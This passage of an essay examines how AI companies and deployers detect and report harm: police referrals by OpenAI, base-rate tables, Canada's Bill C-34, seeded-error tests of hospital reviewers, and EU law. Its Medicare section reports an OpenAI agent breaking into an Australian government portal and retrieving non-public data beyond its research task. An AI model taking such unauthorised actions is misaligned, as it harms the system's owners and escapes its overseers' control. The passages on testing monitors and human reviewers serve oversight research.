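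OpenAI filed dozens of motions on 18 September asking the court to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. It wants the company to pay for a new school, among other costs, and to accept independent audits of its safety practices. The province also objects to the principle that ChatGPT should assume its users mean well, and wants the software to end some violent conversations automatically. Altman publicly apologised in April for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

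The litigation has since spread beyond this case. In October, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others (*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, The Indian Express, 2026).

### The cost of a lower threshold

Reporting more people after a case like this would probably mean reporting many innocent users, because attackers are extremely rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 of whom will carry out an attack (these figures are invented). The company's review flags 9 of the 10, a much better catch rate than the nurses', and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 innocent people. Of the roughly 1,009 people flagged, fewer than 1% are attackers.

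A company can make the threshold stricter or looser, and each step down costs more than the last:

| Threshold (invented figures) | Attackers flagged, out of 10 | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Middle | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from strict to middle flags four more attackers and 900 more innocent people, or 225 innocent people for each additional attacker. Lowering it from middle to low flags the last attacker and 9,000 more innocent people.

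This is why it makes sense to investigate before calling the police. If investigators cleared 95% of the 1,000 innocent people at the middle threshold, but also cleared one of the 9 people who went on to attack, the police would receive 58 names, and about one in seven would be an attacker. Investigators who see more than 100 harmless cases for every real one are likely to miss some, much as nurses miss a rare wrong dose.

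Referrals to the police may still be justified when only a small share of flags are correct. Most people would want somebody to look into a one in 112 chance that a stranger was about to attack a school. Whether a referral is justified depends heavily on how the police respond, since a conversation at the front door is far less harmful to an innocent person than an armed raid. Some of the people counted as innocent here may be in distress or threatening a relative, and could need help even though they would never carry out an attack.

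The invented rates are the weak part of the calculation. No company has published its real rates, and without them nobody can tell which row of the table applies to a given company.

### Privacy and the case for earlier referral

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist made the privacy argument soon after the shooting, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He pointed out that only the user and the company normally see what someone types into a chatbot, so a chat is more like a private message than a social media post. An earlier Canadian bill on online harm had exempted private messages and had not generally required companies to search for harmful content. Geist argued that a duty to find dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private conversations.

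OpenAI already analyses users' conversations. Its software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account and its staff had decided to ban her, so telling the police would have required no additional monitoring. A law requiring companies to report threats to the police could cover only those their reviewers have already found.

Such a duty could still increase monitoring in practice because of the incentives it creates. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes this objection to Canada's current bill, which combines unclear obligations with penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. A company that can be fined for missing a dangerous user, but loses nothing by reporting a harmless one, will report too many people. Eby complains that the present incentives are also bad, since companies set their own thresholds and face no apparent consequences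 for missing them. He wants a national minimum for all of them.

People may also confide less in a chatbot if they think the police could read what they write. This fear might deter a few attackers from using the chatbot to plan attacks. But it might also keep people from mentioning violent thoughts, when the chatbot could have directed them to a doctor or a crisis line.

A company can also alert people other than the police. OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its reviewers see signs that the teenager is in acute distress, but it doesn't show them the conversation. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These options are less intrusive than a police referral, so a company could reasonably use them on weaker evidence. However, a relative is a poor choice if the user has threatened the family.

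Earlier referral to the police is easiest to defend when a trained person has read the whole conversation and found a serious threat to others, and much harder to defend when a company refers someone because of a score.

### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons on 10 June. It would set up a Digital Safety Commission and require companies that run certain chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful chatbot behaviour. The companies would also need measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". The bill's official summary does not mention a duty to call the police, and the government could specify the measures later in regulations.

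The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, which avoids part of Geist's objection. But a company can intervene in a crisis only if it notices one, so the bill's duty to intervene may still encourage monitoring. The Department of Justice Canada's statement *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights that the bill affects.

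Little of this will change soon. Officials told reporters in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. He also criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. Until the government writes those regulations, Canadians depend on thresholds that companies choose for themselves.

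### OpenAI's 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

The figure doesn't show whether the threshold is good. If 1% of the referrals concerned real attackers, OpenAI identified two of them, and if half did, it identified 100. Rijo lists what the company left out, including the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the figures for earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Knowing how many cases investigators considered but did not refer, and whether any of those users later hurt someone, would also help. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would now catch a case like Tumbler Ridge.

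OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports by the company to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. It has no comparable figure for the company's own referrals over violence, so the 200 can't be checked against a published count.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence of success. One is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. If the 54 days began with his arrest, the police arrested him around 20 June, so the referral that led to the arrest was not one of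 the 200.

The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for weeks over things he would never have done. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked the context that OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider. That context matters because a threat written in answer to ChatGPT's question about a story means something different from one that the user volunteers.

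OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not said which figures the report will contain.

### Fewer images for people to check

A better filter can let reviewers examine fewer innocent people without missing more guilty ones. OpenAI announced such an improvement on 16 November 2026, in a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse in images. Older tools compare an image with a database of known abusive images, so they can't recognise new ones. The new classifier examines what the image shows and gives it a risk score, which helps reviewers decide what to look at first.

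In an initial evaluation, the classifier cut the number of images that needed human review by 48% and found roughly the same number of abusive images as OpenAI's existing system. OpenAI also said that the images the classifier flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first two results and isn't separate evidence of quality. If, hypothetically, the existing system flagged 10,000 images and 1,000 were abusive, 10% of its flags would be correct. The classifier would flag 5,200 images and find the same 1,000, so 19% of its flags would be correct.

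Reviewers see fewer harmless images but about as many abusive ones as before, so fewer innocent families' photographs are seen by strangers. Finding as many abusive images as the old system doesn't mean the classifier finds nearly all of them, because both may miss the same ones. Kumari describes the evaluations as internal, while The Indian Express mentions testing with partners. Neither report gives the number of images, so other organisations should measure the classifier on their own material before they reassign reviewers.

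A similar improvement for threats of violence would be harder to achieve and verify. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image by looking at it, because the image is itself the harm. With a violent conversation, the reviewer has to predict what someone may do later, and may never learn whether the prediction was right.

### The Medicare portal: three months to tell the government

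Reporting too late can cause harm even when nobody's privacy is at stake. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get into one Australian government site, then broke into another, a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

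Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
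| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach, and found it only through a review of old test runs. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

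During those 12 weeks, the portal had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password, and the people who could repair it didn't know. They had begun strengthening the system by the working day after they read OpenAI's email, so an earlier warning would very probably have led to an earlier repair. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

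The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering making such notifications mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

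Waiting for more facts is much more justified before reporting a user to the police than before warning an agency about its server, because a false report can put an innocent person in jail. A false alarm about a server takes the agency a few hours to check, so much less evidence should be needed to speak up in a case like the Medicare breach.

The same applies if a nurse at the hospital suspects that a reply with the wrong dosing interval has gone out. Staff should phone the patient within the hour, even if nobody yet knows why the model made the error. If the suspicion is unfounded, the hospital owes the patient an apology for the worry. But if it is right and staff investigate for a week before calling, the patient may take six extra doses of methotrexate.

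## Testing the human check and fixing who answers for it

The hospital planned its review assuming that nurses catch 75% of the harmful drafts they read. To test this, it can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts and count how many the nurses catch.

Few organisations seem to have tested whether people catch errors in AI output. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainee doctors who use software that writes clinical notes, notes that studies of such software in hospitals measure time and workload, not whether doctors catch its errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap at AI companies. Outside testers have planted failures to measure the companies' automated monitors, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

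### Planting the errors

Airports have used this method for years. Their software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener reports it. US clinical laboratories similarly have to test samples for which only the examiner knows the correct results.

The seeded errors should match the risk register. The hospital's pharmacist could take sound drafts and make one change to each, such as replacing "once a week" with "every day", or advice to phone today with advice to wait until Monday. Some of the changes should be deletions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Omissions are hard for people to catch too.

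No seeded error may reach a patient. The safest method is to attach each one to a copy of an old message under a fictional patient's name. The software should block the reply even if the nurse presses "send", then tell her that the draft was a test. If errors were planted in drafts for real patients, a single software fault could poison someone, although the test would look more natural.

The hospital also has to count false alarms. It should mix the seeded drafts with a similar number of fictional drafts that the pharmacist has confirmed are sound, and record how many of these sound drafts the nurses reject or make worse.

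Finally, testers should insert some errors before the software filter. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws across all of an agent's activity, because testing only the flagged items doesn't show what the monitors miss.

### The hospital's result

Suppose the pharmacist adds 100 drafts with seeded errors to the flagged drafts over 20 days, or five a day among 200 real ones. (These figures are invented, like the hospital's others.) At four minutes each, the added drafts take the nurses 20 minutes a day to review.

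The nurses catch 62 of the 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%, so the planned 75% is probably out of reach with the present arrangement. Of the 8 harmful drafts that the filter flags each day, the nurses would miss about 3. With the 2 that the filter misses, about 5 reach patients instead of 4:

8 × (1 − 0.62) + 2 ≈ 5

Based on the interval for the catch rate, the hospital should expect between 4.3 and 5.8 harmful replies a day. Over a year, it should expect about 1,840 instead of the 1,460 it had calculated, which was already too many.

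A smaller test could not have shown this. If the nurses had caught 12 of 20 errors, the interval would have run from 39% to 78%, so the hospital could still have believed its figure of 75%.

The average also depends on which errors the pharmacist plants:

| Seeded error (invented results) | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or interval | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
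| Urgent symptom treated as routine | 30 | 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Important omission | 30 | 13 | 43% | 27% to 61% |

The nurses catch errors best when they can compare the draft with a prescription. If the pharmacist had planted 80 dosing errors and ten of each other kind, the same nurses would have caught about 77 and met the target. The mix of planted errors should therefore resemble the mix in the harmful drafts the model produces, which the hospital can learn from its month of unsent drafts.

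Even 85% is not enough for dosing intervals. If there is one wrong interval every two days and the filter misses a fifth of them, about one would still reach a patient every six days. The register's stopping condition is a single case.

### Catching more by rejecting more

Nurses can raise their catch rate by getting better at telling harmful drafts from sound ones, or just by rejecting more drafts. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend it for thinking about human oversight. A standard measure of the ability to tell the drafts apart is

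d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If the nurses catch 62% of seeded errors and wrongly reject 10% of sound drafts, d′ is 0.31 − (−1.28), or 1.59.

With the same ability, the nurses could catch 75% of harmful drafts by rejecting drafts more readily, but they would then wrongly reject about 18% of the sound ones. The filter flags 192 sound drafts a day, so the nurses would have to write 15 more replies from scratch. At four minutes each, this would take about an hour a day and stop one more harmful draft. That seems well worth it, but the calculation relies on a simplified model of judgment, and nurses may not be able to adjust their caution so precisely. The hospital would have to try the change and test again.

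### How far to trust the score

The best evidence on such tests comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats, since those who caught more planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

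Screeners also caught planted images more often than real items, so the test overstates their detection rate. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked artificial. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect seeded tests to overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The hospital's 62% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Before using the seeded drafts, the pharmacist could ask a colleague to pick them out from real ones, and rewrite any that are easy to identify.

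A team's score can be useful even when its members' individual scores are not. Buser and colleagues found that comparing screeners moderately well took about 100 planted images per screener. When the comparison could affect the person, for example by leading to compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 images on average. If ten nurses share the hospital's 100 errors, each sees only ten, and a nurse who catches five may be as good as one who catches eight. The test measures the hospital's check, so the hospital shouldn't use it to decide anyone's appraisal.

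The hospital should repeat the test every few months and whenever the model changes. It shouldn't conclude too much from small changes in the score, since a rise from 62 to 72 out of 100 could easily be chance. Familiarity with the test can also raise the score. The airport's screeners caught more planted images over the years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

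Seeded errors cover only the harms that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a complementary measure, in which a company records the defects later found in AI-generated work, their severity, and whether a person had reviewed the work. The pharmacist could reread 200 of the flagged drafts that nurses have approved. If the nurses catch 62% of harmful drafts, the sample should contain about three that they missed, and some of those may involve harms that the register doesn't list.

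### Why approvals, overrides and review times are not enough

Most review software already records how often people approve, edit or reject an output and how long they take. These figures take no extra work to collect, but they are not a substitute for a test.

Of the 200 drafts that the hospital's filter flags each day, 8 are harmful. Nurses would approve 96% of the flagged drafts whether they rejected exactly those 8 or missed them all and rejected 8 sound drafts instead. Only someone who knows which drafts are harmful can tell the difference. For the same reason, Anthropic had to plant a command to find out how well people guard against dangerous commands.

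Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, make the same point about edits to AI-drafted replies and notes. Few edits may mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers aren't looking hard enough. A rejection doesn't prove that the model was wrong, either. In a study they cite, AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the disagreements. They recommend having someone decide who was right in each case.

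Some of these figures can still reveal a failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) observes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. But frequent overrides don't show that the review works, because the operator may be overriding the wrong things.

The same goes for review times. A nurse who approves a draft in five seconds has not compared it with the prescription, but one who takes four minutes may have been answering the phone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers may later use to judge performance. They also warn that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If the hospital required four minutes per draft, for example, nurses could leave each draft open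 for that long without checking it.

### Loss of skill

A good result this year may not last if reviewers lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned that operators of automated plants would. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The AI in that study marked possible growths on the video while the doctor examined the patient, and was not generative.

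At four centres in Poland that had introduced the software, 19 experienced doctors worked sometimes with it and sometimes without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

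The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. It measured detection directly, which makes it more relevant to safety than studies that ask people whether they feel less skilled. It is weaker evidence about the nurses, who read text instead of watching video and look for different things.

Evidence on generative AI is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain recordings don't show whether someone would catch a wrong dose.

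The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI, and aviation offers some guidance on what to practise. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. If nurses are similar, they will keep the ability to write a polite letter but lose some of their judgment about what it should say.

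Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between tasks. There is little direct evidence that either remedy helps people who review generated text. The airport screeners moved to another position about every 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues did not compare that with longer spells. Rotation may well help with tiredness within a shift, but it would help less with lost skill unless some of the other tasks involve doing the work without AI.

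Practice need not take much extra time. If a nurse takes four minutes to write a reply and four minutes to check one, she could answer 20 of the 200 flagged messages without a draft and spend no extra time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends periodically measuring what reviewers catch unaided. If the nurses' unaided performance fell over a year, the hospital would know that they were becoming less able to take over from the model.

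### What a reviewer needs

A low catch rate does not show that the nurses are careless. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice and understand it, and have the skill, authority and willingness to intervene. There must also be an intervention that would work in the time left.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control without these things. It adds protection by the organisation to the list. The hospital can check for each of them:

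| The nurse needs | At the hospital | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four minutes per flagged draft, and permission to take longer | Compare the day's queue with the hours on the rota |
| Information | The patient's message and prescription beside the draft | Seed an error that only the prescription reveals |
| Competence | The ability to answer the message herself | Ask her to answer some messages without a draft |
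| Authority | The power to delete any draft, and a pharmacist on call who can stop the model | Hold a drill and time how long the stop takes |
| Protection from penalty | No sanction for an honest false alarm | Find out what happened to the last nurse who raised one |

The drill matters because noticing a problem may take less time than acting on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. At the hospital, a delay of that length would let through about 20 flagged drafts if they arrived evenly over the day.

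Protection is probably the easiest to neglect. Everyone can see the queue when a nurse stops the model for a false alarm, but a nurse who approves a bad draft has usually done the same as her colleagues. A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls memos that tell people to "review carefully" theatre, and recommends rules that expect people to stop when something looks slightly wrong. The hospital should also drop any target for drafts approved per hour, because such a target would penalise the nurses who check.

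### The moral crumple zone

If the nurse lacks these things, the organisation may still hold her responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

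One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable readings. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. The pilots made mistakes, but "pilot error" is an incomplete explanation because the design of the automation had affected both how much practice they had and what they could understand in those few minutes.

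Rules for AI in medicine may create the same arrangement. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that checking by the clinician is the central safeguard against AI error in official guidance on software that writes clinical notes. Australian guidance leaves the clinician responsible for the accuracy of the notes, and the medical regulator in Manitoba tells doctors to "verify and validate" generated content. Such rules give the clinician a reason to read the note, but they don't address what happens if competent clinicians reading at a normal pace miss many of the errors.

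Once the hospital has tested its nurses and found that they catch 62% of harmful drafts, it knows that about three a day will get past them, whoever is on duty. If managers keep the system running, they have foreseen that harm and accepted it, so they should answer for it. They can't reasonably treat each missed draft as a surprising lapse by the nurse whose name is on it.

This doesn't excuse every individual mistake. If a nurse approves 50 drafts without opening them, she is responsible for that. The test also offers a fairer standard for less clear cases. When 57% of seeded omissions get past her colleagues, a nurse who misses one has performed normally. If nearly everyone catches a certain error, investigators have more reason to ask why she missed it, though they should first ask about her workload that day.

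### Green's case against oversight rules

Elish is concerned with what happens to the operator, while Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can also make it easier to adopt a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. He argues from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm's advice is wrong, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. If critics object that a system is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the seller can avoid responsibility for the system's faults.

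Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm to help make a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

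One answer to Green is to accept that overseers are unreliable and design institutions around that. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux borrows from democracies, which limit the power of officials because they may fail. He proposes principles such as justification, collective decisions, limited terms for overseers, and review by courts. These fit with much of Green's remedy. The two differ mainly in emphasis, with Laux focusing more on repairing oversight and Green more on deciding whether the system should exist.

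Gaube, Laux and colleagues cite Green's warning about an illusion of control, but still regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, provided that organisations judge it by whether it reduces harm. They also want several layers of oversight, so that someone examines the system's errors over months while others check single outputs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who supervises a system and can step in may protect people better than one who has to take part in every decision. Green's evidence is about people who follow an algorithm's advice in individual cases, so it doesn't settle whether other forms of oversight work.

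A strict version of Green's rule could also block useful tools indefinitely, even where the existing human decisions are worse, because evidence that oversight works is hard to get before anyone uses the system. Seeded errors weaken this objection considerably, because the hospital could run the test during its month of unsent drafts, before any patient receives one. The test still can't determine how well oversight must work to be acceptable.

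Green's requirement for evidence in advance could easily apply to a private hospital, even though he wrote about governments and a private hospital has no voters to consult. The hospital's board could refuse to approve the system until it had seen the catch rate. It could also include patients among the people who decide whether five harmful replies a day is acceptable, though that group would be very unlikely to say yes.

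### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes this as a requirement that someone be able to override the system, not that someone be present.

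If the hospital's tool counted as high-risk, Article 26 would require the hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital would also have to monitor the system and suspend its use if it had reason to think the system posed a serious enough risk. These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs, but Article 26 doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have or expressly protect a nurse who stops the system by mistake.

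The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

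The Generative AI Profile, published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative models. It treats automation bias and overreliance as part of a risk it calls "human-AI configuration". It suggests programmes that test people's proficiency in managing the risks of generative AI, and advises organisations to keep those tests separate from tests of the model's capabilities. It also recommends continually tracking the outcomes of people and AI working together. A seeded-error test would be a good way to follow this advice, but the Profile doesn't prescribe one or set a passing score.

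None of these texts requires anyone to measure how often people catch the system's errors. Article 9 of the AI Act does require developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, and Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A hospital could therefore receive an accuracy figure for the model without any measure of how often its nurses catch the model's errors.

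A regulator might reasonably read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring some evidence that oversight works, and a seeded test would be strong evidence. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that thresholds for effectiveness are hard to specify when nobody has a true measure of "safe enough", and Gaube and colleagues note that the legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. A 62% catch rate might be excellent for spelling mistakes and unacceptable for lethal doses, so a single required rate for every high-risk system would make little sense.

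The law can be more specific when the task is narrow, as it is in airport security. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold. For AI, lawmakers could leave out a universal minimum and instead require each deployer to measure its own catch rate and report it with the false alarm rate and the types of error planted. Deployers would then have an incentive to plant easy errors, as the hospital could have done by planting more wrong doses. Someone outside the organisation would therefore have to choose the errors or at least inspect them.
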